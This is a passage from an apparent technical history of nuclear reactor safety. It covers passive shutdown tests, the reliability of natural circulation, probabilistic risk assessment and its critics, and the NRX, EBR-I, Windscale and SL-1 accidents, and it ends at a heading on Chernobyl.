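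Feedback can also change when the fuel changes. In 1987, FFTF's operators replaced some of its assemblies with a new design, and the feedback from fuel temperature dropped by 19 percent. The bending of hot fuel assemblies also affects feedback. Chang and colleagues allowed for a small positive contribution from bending at EBR-II, and a similar effect helped melt the core of its predecessor, EBR-I, in 1955. A plant that depends on passive shutdown would have to keep measuring its feedback, as Lucoff recommended, rather than rely on a test from the year it opened.

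Both EBR-II tests cut off heat removal and left the reactor to respond, so they did not test a sudden addition of reactivity, such as the withdrawal of a control rod. The team had disabled the rod motors because a moving rod could have overwhelmed the feedback. Chang and colleagues listed rod withdrawal as work still to do and suggested giving the rods so little reactivity that withdrawing one could not cause much harm. They planned to run the plant between 40 and 100 percent power without moving the rods, using the pumps to set the power. That approach has a different weakness, because if the secondary circuit suddenly cools the sodium too much, the feedback that protected the reactor in 1986 raises the power instead.

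The whole-plant tests did not boil sodium either. Knowledge of that stage again comes from small bundles, such as seven British fuel pins destroyed in the TREAT pulse reactor, and these tests have the same problems of scale as any other bundle test. Engineers can also run whole-plant tests at the end of a reactor's life. Before closing Phénix, a larger oxide-fuelled sodium reactor, French engineers ran natural-circulation and rod-withdrawal tests on it, and the IAEA organised institutes from eight countries to compare their calculations with the measurements. The natural-circulation test did include a scram, but the power had already dropped considerably by then.

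### How reliable is natural circulation?

Passive systems can fail even though they need no pumps or electricity. NEA's *Status Report on Reliability of Thermal-Hydraulic Passive Systems* (2024) warns that weak forces such as buoyancy may not be enough to establish a stable flow in accident conditions, and that designers have to demonstrate that they are. The report accepts that passive features work in older water-cooled reactors, where they have been studied for decades. Newer designs depend on such features more heavily, and whether they work there is not yet settled.

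At EBR-II, a pump with four hundred times the pressure of natural circulation can push coolant past a partly blocked channel or a badly placed pocket of gas. Natural circulation may not be strong enough to do this, and Argonne's calculations went wrong at the lowest flows for reasons nobody found. A successful test covers one plant in one condition, with clean pipes and a crew that has just checked everything. It gives little evidence of how often, over forty years, a valve would be in the wrong position when the pumps stopped. The NEA study leaves out mechanical and electrical failures of that kind.

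## Probabilistic analysis and the record of operating reactors

Severe reactor accidents are so rare that counting them gives little information about their frequency for a very long time. Since the 1970s, engineers have therefore calculated the expected frequency from how often parts fail and people make mistakes, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Its best-known result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents with serious fuel damage per reactor per year.

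### What an accident-free record can prove

Suppose accidents happen at random, at a steady rate of r per reactor per year. The chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is

e^(−rN)

which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. If no accident has happened in N reactor-years, then with 95 percent confidence

r < 3/N

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that American water-cooled power reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. Under the statistical rule of three, if no meltdowns occur in n reactor-years, the meltdown rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. The record therefore ruled out only rates above 3/200, or about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average three meltdowns every two years.

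Engineers would need 300,000 reactor-years without an accident to support a core-melt rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the order of magnitude that IRSN gives. The world's roughly 440 reactors would take nearly 700 years to accumulate that much operation. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 470,000 reactor-years.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions trans-scientific, meaning that they are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples came from radiation biology. Extrapolating from high doses suggests that 150 millirem of X-rays would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, but checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice. Another was a catastrophic reactor accident with a calculated probability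 of 1 in 10 million per year. Measuring that probability would require running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and by the rule of three even this would be only a third of the operating time needed.

Weinberg also distrusted the calculation because nobody could prove they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. A letter to *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The two reactor problems seem to differ in this way, since enough reactor-years would eventually reveal the accident rate if the reactors stayed the same, but no search can prove that a list of possible failures is complete.

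Weinberg wanted scientists to answer whatever part of such a question they could. For the rest, he thought the best available method was a formal hearing in which opponents cross-examine each other, like those the Atomic Energy Commission held before licensing a reactor.

### Early estimates

The Commission had wanted to quantify the risk of a major accident since the 1950s. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that a 1957 study estimated that a very bad accident would kill 3,400 people, and that a poll of experts put its probability at around 1 in a million per year. When the Commission updated the study in 1965, a contractor working from the short operating record could conclude only that a major accident would occur no more than once in 500 reactor-years, which would allow two accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined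 judgment with failure data, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff thought such estimates were useless, and the Commission did not publish the update.

### Two pumps and a shared cause

Bell Labs developed a better method, the fault tree, for the American missile programme in 1962. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works.

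Suppose a plant loses its normal supply of cooling water once every ten years and then needs one of two emergency pumps. The event tree has a single branching point, where the core survives if either pump runs and melts if neither does.

The fault tree gives the probability at that point. A pump fails if its motor does not start (5 times in 1,000), if its valve stays shut (3 in 1,000), or if it is out of service for repair (2 in 1,000). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds them and gets 1 in 100. But the core melts only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies the two probabilities:

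0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

Probabilistic analysis can estimate an accident probability of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year without 300,000 reactor-years of operation, because it uses the failure rates of individual components. A few thousand test starts, for example, are enough to measure how often a pump fails to start.

The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. A mechanic may have left both valves shut, or one fire may burn both sets of cables. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If a share c of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable every pump at once, and p is the probability that one pump fails, then

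P(both fail) ≈ cp + [(1 − c)p]²

If one failure in ten is of this kind, the probability that both pumps fail rises from 0.0001 to 0.00108, and core damage becomes about eleven times as likely. The table also shows the effect of adding a third pump.

| | Two pumps | Three pumps |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| One failure in ten shared | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 10,000 |

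The third pump reduces the risk by only 7 percent when the shared cause is included, whereas it would make the plant a hundred times safer if the failures were independent. The result depends almost entirely on c, which is much harder to measure than p because the shared cause appears only once in 1,000 demands in this example. Core damage would happen about once in 50,000 years if c were 1 percent, and about once in 5,000 years if it were 20 percent.

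In 1969, General Electric and the Commission's staff disagreed over how often a reactor would fail to scram when it needed to. General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion, an estimate that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the Commission, called "nonsense". Multiplication easily produces odds that low, since five independent devices that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would all fail together once in a quadrillion. The staff preferred 1 in 1,000. A consultant who had arrived at the same figure allowed for shared causes of failure, such as a manufacturing defect. A shared cause had already disabled the scram relays of a West German reactor.

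The best-known American case happened in March 1975 at Browns Ferry in Alabama. A technician using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. According to Walker, the fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor, including systems meant to back each other up.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk posed by a whole plant. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Commission's leaders mostly hoped for reassurance. One commissioner, James Ramey, said he would oppose the study if it showed a single death.

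The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years and about four million dollars. Its main innovation was to join the two kinds of tree. Event trees set out the possible accidents, and fault trees supplied the probability at each branch. The team then added up the results:

core damage frequency = sum of (frequency of initiating event × probability that the necessary systems fail)

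To calculate risk, the analysts also had to estimate the consequences of damage, which they did for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

Their estimate for core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors the United States expected to have by 1980. This surprised nearly everyone. As late as May 1973, Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough figure of 1 in a million for a core melt with serious health effects, and Wellock writes that regulators had long considered a meltdown a one-in-a-million event. Some staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited a review of the 1974 draft that described its accident probabilities as generally too pessimistic.

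Unexpectedly, most of the risk in Rasmussen's results came from small breaks, human error and common-cause failures. The 1972–73 hearing on emergency cooling had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe.

The public heard more about the study's summary, which was far more reassuring. According to the summary, most core melts would kill nobody because little radioactive material would escape. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 people would occur among 100 reactors about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would kill that many by hitting an American town. It put the uncertainty in these probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

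### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that its error range was too narrow, but could not say by how much.

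The reviewers found some mistakes that understated the risk and others that overstated it. The study had too little data on many parts, used some wrong statistical methods, and dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts. The reviewers also doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But Rasmussen's team had often chosen pessimistic values out of regulatory habit, and had not allowed for operators improvising, as operators had at Browns Ferry. The calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly.

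Even so, Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They also criticised the NRC for ignoring the study's finding that small breaks and human error were important contributors to the risk, since neither had much priority in the agency's research. One member of the group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt rate well below the limit set by operating experience.

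The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). It no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It told its staff they could still use the estimates to compare designs or accidents, but not as the main basis for a decision.

Ten weeks later, a stuck valve and operator errors caused the core melt at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had not predicted that exact accident, because the pressurised water reactor they had analysed came from a different manufacturer. But the accident was in effect a small break made worse by human error. The study's reputation recovered, and Wellock records that the NRC began to put the study's findings into its rules.

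The accident was weaker evidence for the estimate itself. American water-cooled reactors had by then run for perhaps 450 reactor-years, so if the risk was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt that early was about 2 percent. The study had also assumed that a melted core would eventually breach the containment, but at Three Mile Island the fuel did not get through the reactor vessel.

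The industry's experts continued to defend the estimates. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* finds that the average estimate was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and that the error range was too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compares the predictions with operating experience and cites a finding that the error range was perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so. Both sides therefore accepted that the range was probably too narrow.

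### Later estimates and the accidents so far

In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a draft successor to an earlier risk study, covering five plants, and arranged for outside experts to review it. Most owners of American plants have since made their own assessments. The NRC uses 1 in 10,000 per year as a benchmark for core damage. Estimates for newer designs are much lower. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) cites 1 in 1.6 million for the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR) and 1 in 2.4 million for Westinghouse's AP1000.

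By late 2026 the world's power reactors had run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents had destroyed large cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. Smaller amounts of fuel had melted at Fermi 1, the reactor near Detroit that the Atomic Energy Commission approved in 1956, and at Chapelcross in Scotland, Lucens in Switzerland and, twice, Saint-Laurent in France. The accident rate depends heavily on which of these events are counted.

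| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years (rounded) | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents that destroyed large cores | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Large cores destroyed | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus the five smaller melts | 10 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Large cores destroyed, United States only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents that destroyed large cores, since 1987 | 1 | 16,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

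The second row gives the rate at which the average owner loses a reactor, so it includes all three reactors lost at Fukushima. But one tsunami disabled all three, so they count as a single piece of evidence about how often such accidents happen. They are also an example of common-cause failure across a site, which an assessment of one reactor at a time does not show.

So few accidents allow only a rough estimate of the accident rate. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with any rate between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year. That range includes Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 but excludes a worldwide average of 1 in 100,000. At that lower rate, only about one in 900 periods of 20,000 reactor-years would have three or more accidents.

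Downer and Ramana conclude that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted, even on cautious assumptions. They cite a 2016 statistical analysis by Suvrat Raju, who found the estimates untenable given the data. The objection is fair when figures such as 1 in a million are applied to the reactors of the 1970s. It is weaker against the new designs, which have not run long enough to confirm or refute their estimates. It is weaker still against Rasmussen's figure, since the observed accident rate is only three to five times higher.

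The average over seventy years may also overstate the present risk. *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Wellock's history of risk assessment, reports that the rate of nuclear "events", mostly small failures, fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Plants improved in many ways in those years, so risk assessment accounts for only part of the decline. Fewer small failures should mean fewer large ones, although some large failures, such as Fukushima, do not begin with a small one.

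Many estimates of core damage frequency leave out external events such as earthquakes and floods. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety case for the British EPR, covers only accidents that begin inside the plant, so analysts have to assess external events separately. A core damage frequency is of little use to readers who don't know which hazards it includes.

### Learning from near misses

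Analysts can get more out of the record by including accidents that almost happened. They take a real event, enter the failures that occurred as certain, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump that turns out to have been broken. In the two-pump plant, losing the normal water supply while one pump was out of service would count as 1 in 100 of a core melt, if the pumps were independent. Adding up these fractions gives a rough estimate of the accident rate:

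core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) / N

Ten such events in 10,000 reactor-years would give 1 in 100,000. The NRC calls these events precursors and has analysed them since around the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The Browns Ferry fire is among the worst on its list.

In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and then its emergency supply. Twelve equipment failures occurred within about twenty minutes, several from a common cause, and a relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island. Two operators ran down to locked basement rooms and restarted the pumps by hand.

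A later risk estimate for the same plant proved far too low. In 2001 the owner wanted to postpone an inspection for cracks, and the NRC accepted an estimate that the delay would add about 5 in a million to the probability of core damage. During the inspection in 2002, workers found that leaking coolant had corroded a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's later precursor analysis put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, more than a thousand times the earlier figure.

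Precursor analysis has the advantage of starting from real events, including ones no one had imagined. But it still has to model the rest of the accident, using the same doubtful assumptions about what else might fail.

### Failures outside the model

Davis-Besse illustrates the argument that Downer and Ramana make about reactors in general. Engineers learn how reliable most machines are by watching them in service, but they have to work out a reactor's reliability from tests of its parts and a theory of how those parts interact. To support a claim of one failure in millions of years, that theory must be almost perfect, because even a small chance that it is wrong outweighs the chance of failure it predicts.

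A little arithmetic makes the point. If a model gives a rate p, there is a probability q that the model is badly wrong, and the rate would then be p′, the overall estimate is

(1 − q)p + qp′

Let p be 1 in a million and p′ be 1 in 5,000, which is close to the historical record. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, the overall estimate is about 1 in 90,000, and making p smaller would hardly change it.

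The main case is the AP1000. After an accident, water and a natural draught of air cool its steel containment vessel, and the air flows through openings in the surrounding concrete building. Arnold Gundersen, a former industry executive, argued that these openings would make a radioactive leak more likely and more serious. The design needs fewer pumps, but engineers have less experience of how its cooling might fail. By the rule of three, engineers would need some 7 million accident-free reactor-years to confirm its estimated core-melt frequency.

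The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects to more ordinary assumptions. It says risk assessments assume that plants obey every safety requirement, although inspectors and owners report more than a thousand violations a year. It says they also assume that designs have no faults, ageing does no damage and reactor vessels cannot fail.

Downer and Ramana go further, arguing that engineers design the plant without the same knowledge they lack when they predict failures, so reactors should be unreliable for the same reason that their reliability is unknowable. This seems too strong, because designers can leave a margin for things they do not understand. The pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K left such a margin for emergency cooling, and LOFT later showed that it was large. The argument does undermine confidence in very small estimates of failure probability.

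Defenders of the method can concede most of this. Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy is to combine the calculated probabilities with engineering judgment, and for many purposes the total hardly matters. Write the true core damage frequency as

F = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … + U

where each f is an accident in the model and U stands for everything the analysts have missed. If f₁ is much larger than the other terms, fixing its cause makes the plant safer by that amount, whatever U may be. Rasmussen's team drew attention to small breaks and human error in this way, with a total that nobody could verify.

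Even a ranking can be wrong. An analyst who ignored common causes would recommend the third emergency pump as a hundredfold improvement, when separating the cables of the first two might reduce the risk far more. U matters a great deal when an owner uses the calculation to show that a plant is safe enough to omit a safety measure. To find a weak point, analysts need only be right about that point, but to justify postponing the inspection at Davis-Besse, they had to be right that nothing important was missing. The NRC's July 2026 proposal to allow risk-based criteria would make this harder use more common.

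## Accidents during non-routine work: EBR-I, Windscale and SL-1

Several of the worst reactor accidents of the 1950s and early 1960s began at low power or during a shutdown, while people were testing or maintaining the reactor. They had often changed the cooling for the job, switched off instruments or automatic trips, or moved the control rods in an unusual way. Early risk assessments mostly assumed that an accident would begin with the reactor running at full power.

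In December 1952, an accident occurred at NRX, a 30-megawatt research reactor at Chalk River in Canada. Staff were preparing measurements at very low power and had reduced the cooling of some fuel rods. According to Lewis (1953), *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952*, an operator opened the wrong valves and raised several of the neutron-absorbing shut-off rods. The supervisor went down to the basement, corrected the valves and assumed that the rods had dropped back. Two or three had stuck on the way down, but the warning lights in the control room went out anyway, because they showed only whether a rod was fully raised. The supervisor then telephoned his assistant but named the wrong pair of buttons to press, and the assistant raised four more rods. When the assistant tried to drop them, only one fell all the way. Water boiled around the poorly cooled fuel, which increased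 the reactivity, and some of the fuel melted. Cross (1980), in *The CR Accident in 1952*, estimates that the reactor ran at perhaps 100 megawatts for less than 20 seconds and thinks that normal cooling might have prevented any harm.

### EBR-I: a test of suspected positive feedback

EBR-I, the predecessor of EBR-II, was a fast reactor in Idaho with a core about the size of a football, cooled by a liquid alloy of sodium and potassium. After Argonne installed a second core in 1954, the staff noticed that heating it could raise the reactivity, and that this effect was stronger than in the first core. According to Kittel, Novick and Buchanan's *The EBR-I Meltdown*, Argonne then ran the reactor under various conditions to look for the cause.

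Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, wanted the fuel to reach 500°C in the test of 29 November 1955, so the operators stopped the coolant pumps. They also disconnected the trip that would have scrammed the reactor if its power rose too quickly, and set the power trips well above normal operating power. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Zinn had warned the Atomic Energy Commission that a badly timed scram could melt the core. The operators planned to shut the reactor down by hand at 1,500 kilowatts, or sooner if the power began to double every second.

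They started at about 11 watts and withdrew the rods far enough to give a period of about a minute.

| Time from start | Power | Reactor period |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 0.5 kW | 54 seconds |
| 480 seconds | 50 kW | 18 seconds |
| 490 seconds | 106 kW | 10 seconds |
| 495 seconds | 215 kW | 5 seconds |
| 499 seconds | 1,000 kW | 0.9 seconds |

In the last 19 seconds, the power grew twentyfold because the core added reactivity as it heated up. At a constant period of 54 seconds, the power would have grown by about 40 percent.

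At about 499 seconds the operator called for a shutdown. An assistant misunderstood and used a slow-moving control rod, which held the power back only for a moment. The operator then pressed the right button, about two seconds late, and one of the power trips went off at about the same time. The fast scram dropped the uranium cup that surrounded the core and reflected neutrons into it, which ended the excursion. Later calculations gave a peak power of about 9 megawatts. Reactivity had reached about 84 cents, so the reactor melted without becoming prompt critical.

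The operators saw little of this. The power trace went off the chart for about two seconds. The thermocouple meant to track the fuel temperature had failed and read no higher than about 200°C, and a slower instrument peaked at about 650°C. Kittel and colleagues later found that 40 to 50 percent of the core had melted, at temperatures between about 850 and 1,400°C. There was no explosion, and the crew left the building when radiation alarms sounded about 15 minutes later. Nobody received a serious dose. The Commission kept the accident from the public until the press reported it in April 1956.

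Because the thermocouple failed, the test did not produce the matched record of reactivity and fuel temperature it was designed to obtain. It did confirm that the feedback was real and strong, and the damaged core helped to explain it. According to Idaho National Laboratory, each fuel rod was clamped at both ends and hotter on one side, so it bent towards that side and brought the uranium closer together. Touran (2022) adds that the plate holding the tops of the rods also warped as it warmed, which spread them apart and lowered the reactivity. If the fuel heated up before the plate did, the inward bending had the larger effect. A fast rise in power with the coolant stopped could therefore reveal an instability that did not appear during slower changes.

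In 1957 Argonne installed a third core with spacers to hold the fuel rigid, and it reached full power without the instability. This showed that the fault lay in one core's mechanical design, which mattered for the larger fast reactors then being designed. The last second of the excursion is less well understood. Lellouche (1975), in *The EBR-I Incident*, found that calculations fit the record far better under the assumption that the coolant had also begun to add reactivity.

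Argonne also wanted to know whether the melting itself had stopped the chain reaction. The calculations suggested that the falling cup had stopped it. If the cup had not fallen, the core would have released at least 25 megajoules before it spread out enough to shut itself down, compared with the estimated 14 megajoules released in the accident.

### Windscale: energy stored in graphite

Britain's two Windscale piles, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Each was a large block of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium rods in aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels and up a tall chimney.

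Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of their places in the crystal. A displaced atom holds extra energy, which it gives up as heat when it returns. In hot graphite the atoms return continually, but the Windscale piles ran cool enough for this "Wigner energy" to build up. If it was released spontaneously it could overheat the pile, so operators periodically warmed the graphite to release it.

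Such a release can run away. Let S be the energy stored in each gram and c the heat needed to warm a gram by one degree. The graphite goes on heating itself, with no help from the reactor, wherever

−dS/dT > c

because each degree of warming then releases more heat than the next degree requires. At a few hundred degrees, c is roughly 1.3 joules. A release of 400 joules per gram would therefore warm the graphite by about 300 degrees if no heat escaped.

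By October 1957 the operators had done this eight times. Some pockets of graphite had kept their energy, and the operators had sometimes heated the pile a second time to release it. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the accident happened during "a routine maintenance operation", with no special experiment under way (Hansard, 1957).

The operators shut down Pile No. 1 early on 7 October. According to EBSCO, they switched off the fans that evening and restarted the chain reaction at low power to warm the graphite. By the next morning some thermocouples showed the pile cooling, and the staff concluded that the release of stored energy was dying out. They began a second heating at 11:05 a.m.

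A committee under William Penney, a physicist who had led the British atomic bomb programme, investigated within weeks. It concluded that the second heating was the main cause of the accident, because the operators had applied it too soon and too fast. Other thermocouples had shown the temperature still rising in parts of the graphite. The thermocouples were also placed to cover the regions that ran hottest in normal operation, but the hottest region during a Wigner release was nearer the front of the pile. The operators had no detailed manual for the procedure. The committee thought that the extra heat had probably burst a fuel can and that the uranium inside had begun to burn, but it could not rule out that a cartridge of lithium and magnesium, used to make tritium, had failed first.

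Temperatures kept rising during 9 and 10 October, according to the official account cited in Hansard (1986). The staff let air through the pile to cool it, not knowing that this also fed a fire. They suspected damaged fuel only when radioactivity in the chimney rose. On the afternoon of 10 October they opened a channel and saw the metal glowing red. They pushed fuel out of the surrounding channels to make a firebreak, and tried carbon dioxide without success. The next morning they pumped in water, despite the risk of a hydrogen explosion, then shut off the air, and the fire went out.

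Filters at the top of the chimney caught some of the radioactive material, but much of the iodine escaped. The authorities stopped the sale of milk from an area that Thompson and Beckerley (1964), in *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety*, put at about 200 square miles (520 square kilometres). They judged that the accident had not seriously affected public health. The first official estimate of the iodine-131 released was 20,000 curies, but in 2007 the scientists John Garland and Richard Wakeford more than doubled it. They also raised the estimate for polonium-210, which early official accounts had left out. Their figures imply about 240 cancers over the following decades, too few to detect among cancers with other causes.

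The public did not see the full inquiry report for thirty years. According to *Windscale accident papers released* (Learning on Screen, 1988), a catalogue record of a news report, Macmillan ordered a rewrite after warnings that Penney's version would damage confidence in the nuclear industry. In 1958 a second committee recommended better instruments for Pile No. 2 before its next Wigner release (Hansard, 1958), but neither pile ran again.

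### SL-1: one rod lifted by hand

SL-1 was the prototype of a small power plant that the U.S. Army wanted for remote bases. Its operators shut it down on 23 December 1960. On the evening of 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting the control-rod drives, which other workers had taken apart to put measuring wires into the core. To reconnect the drives, they had to lift each rod a few inches by hand.

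Lifting the central rod alone could start the chain reaction. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?* cites reconstructions in which the reactor became critical when the rod was about 17 inches (42 centimetres) up and prompt critical at 20 inches (51 centimetres). No stop prevented anyone from lifting it that far. The nuclear instruments were off, and nobody was in the control room.

The core was also in poor condition. Neutron-absorbing boron strips on the fuel had corroded and lost material, which reduced the margin by which the control rods kept the reactor shut down. The strips had bowed too, and may have narrowed the channels in which the rods moved. The rods had often stuck.

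At 9:01 p.m. the central rod came up about 20 inches. What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* gives a reactor period of 4 milliseconds, a peak of about 20 gigawatts and a total release of 130 megajoules, close to the figure for the last BORAX-I test. Steam formed in the core and threw the two metres of water above it against the lid at about 49 metres a second. When moving water stops suddenly, the pressure rises by roughly

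Δp = ρcv

where ρ is the density of the water, c the speed of sound in it and v its speed. This works out at about 720 bar, and the investigators' own figure was 10,000 pounds per square inch, or 690 bar. This "water hammer" blew heavy plugs out of the lid and lifted the whole vessel about 2.7 metres. All three men died.

Nobody knows why the rod went so high. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the board of inquiry could not yet say with certainty what had started the explosion. It thought a man could hardly have moved the rod so far and so fast by accident, unless the rod had stuck and then come free while he was pulling hard. Witnesses said the central rod had never given trouble, but the records showed that it had failed to fall freely at least once. The board found no evidence of sabotage. *AEC's Pittman Reports on the SL-1 Accident*, in *Nucleonics*, still mentioned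 the loss of boron as another possible trigger.

General Electric then took the reactor apart, and its engineers found the central rod jammed at the 20-inch position. They also built a mock-up with rods of the same weight and had men of different strengths lift them, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*. The *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 Thru July 1962* concludes that lifting by hand was the only means of withdrawal that could explain the evidence. What is Nuclear adds that the lift needed less than a man's full strength. This removes the board's main reason for thinking the rod had stuck, but does not rule that out. A stuck rod, a misjudged pull and a deliberate act would all have left the same wreckage, and no witness survived.

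Although the board was uncertain about the last pull, it thought that a prudent operator would not have run the reactor in that condition without a thorough review. An earlier study of the boron problem had recommended ending fuel inspections and continuing to operate. The training procedure for the rod drives listed the mechanical steps but did not explain the danger of lifting a rod too far. The board held the contractor directly responsible, but found that several Commission offices shared the blame and that their duties for checking safety were unclear. A commissioner later told Congress that no future design would let a single rod make a reactor critical (Idaho National Laboratory).

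Thompson and Beckerley count SL-1 as the third recorded accident caused by someone withdrawing a control rod by hand. In one of the earlier cases, in June 1952, four people received radiation doses at Argonne, the laboratory that later designed SL-1. They say such accidents recurred partly because nobody had written the lesson down.

### What the cases have in common

| Accident | Kind of work | Hazard known beforehand | Missing information |
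|---|---|---|---|
| NRX, 1952 | Preparing an experiment | Faulty switches on the shut-off rods | Which rods had stuck |
| EBR-I, 1955 | Experiment | Positive feedback and possible melting | Temperature of the fuel |
| Windscale, 1957 | Maintenance | Uneven release of stored energy | Temperature of the hottest region |
| SL-1, 1961 | Maintenance | Sticking rods and loss of boron | Any sign of rising power |

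EBR-I was the only one of the three accidents in which the staff deliberately approached a known danger. They had a plan for stopping and told the Commission what might go wrong. Their mistake was to leave so little time to stop that one misunderstood instruction could ruin the core. The maintenance work at the other two reactors received less scrutiny, although it killed three people at SL-1 and contaminated the countryside around Windscale. At Windscale, eight earlier releases of stored energy had made a hazardous operation look ordinary. At SL-1, the board specifically regretted that people regarded moving the rods during assembly as routine.

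In each case the instruments suited normal operation better than the work being done. Thompson and Beckerley list three other accidents in which instruments were off, at Los Alamos in 1949, Vinca in Yugoslavia in 1958 and Saclay in France in 1960. These make it hard to dismiss SL-1 as a freak accident, but they do not show how much having instruments off raises the risk. Measuring that would also require counting the times when instruments were off and no accident happened.

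The same objection applies to the accidents in this section, since they appear here because they happened during non-routine work. Plenty of such work ended well, including the eight earlier Wigner releases and the shutdown tests at EBR-II. Most reactors of the 1950s were also experimental, so non-routine work took up much of their time. A fair comparison needs both the share of accidents that occur in a given state and the share of time reactors spend in it:

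relative accident rate = share of accidents / share of time

### Incidents at low power and during shutdown

The best available figures on how incidents divide by reactor operating state come from Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), who collected about 900 events at civilian nuclear facilities in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*. They judged that 430 of the events at power plants had some relevance to core damage. Of these, 74 percent happened at full power, 15 percent while the reactor was powering up or down, and 11 percent with the reactor cold.

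Suppose a typical reactor spends 80 percent of its time at full power, 18 percent cold and 2 percent changing power. The relative event rates would then be about 0.9, 0.6 and 7.5. An event would be about eight times as likely in an hour of changing power as in an hour at full power, and a cold reactor would be somewhat safer than a running one. If reactors spent 5 percent of their time changing power instead, it would be only about three times as risky. The finding that changing power is riskier is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much riskier it is.

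Even the direction of the difference needs careful interpretation. Power level is a poor guide to whether work is routine, because operators also test equipment at full power and every reactor routinely starts up and shuts down. North America accounts for 55 percent of the events but only 29 percent of the world's reactor operating time, which probably reflects openness in reporting more than danger. Event counts also don't measure severity.

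A reactor may have fewer incidents while shut down, but less protection when one occurs. Nuclear Engineering International points out that the rules allow more safety equipment to be out of service during shutdown, that some of the remaining equipment may have to be started by hand, and that the reactor vessel and containment may be open.

Maintenance causes many incidents at modern plants. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and its partners analysed 921 maintenance-related events from 2002 to 2013 and found no significant differences between reactor designs. Ballesteros (2017) reports that 57 percent of the events could have affected a safety function, and that common causes included work done incorrectly, faulty written procedures and weak management. Similar problems were present at SL-1. Because the study included only maintenance-related events, the total cannot show whether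 maintenance is riskier than normal operation.

Wheatley and colleagues would not accept NRX, EBR-I, Windscale or SL-1 as evidence about commercial power stations. They call it misleading to include experimental reactors, which were small, or weapons plants, which had a different purpose and oversight. This is a good reason to leave the four out of an accident rate, but a weaker reason to ignore how they happened, since commercial plants also have misleading instruments and instructions that people misunderstand. On their list of commercial accidents that seriously damaged a core, only Chernobyl began during a test.

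## The Chernobyl test of April 1986

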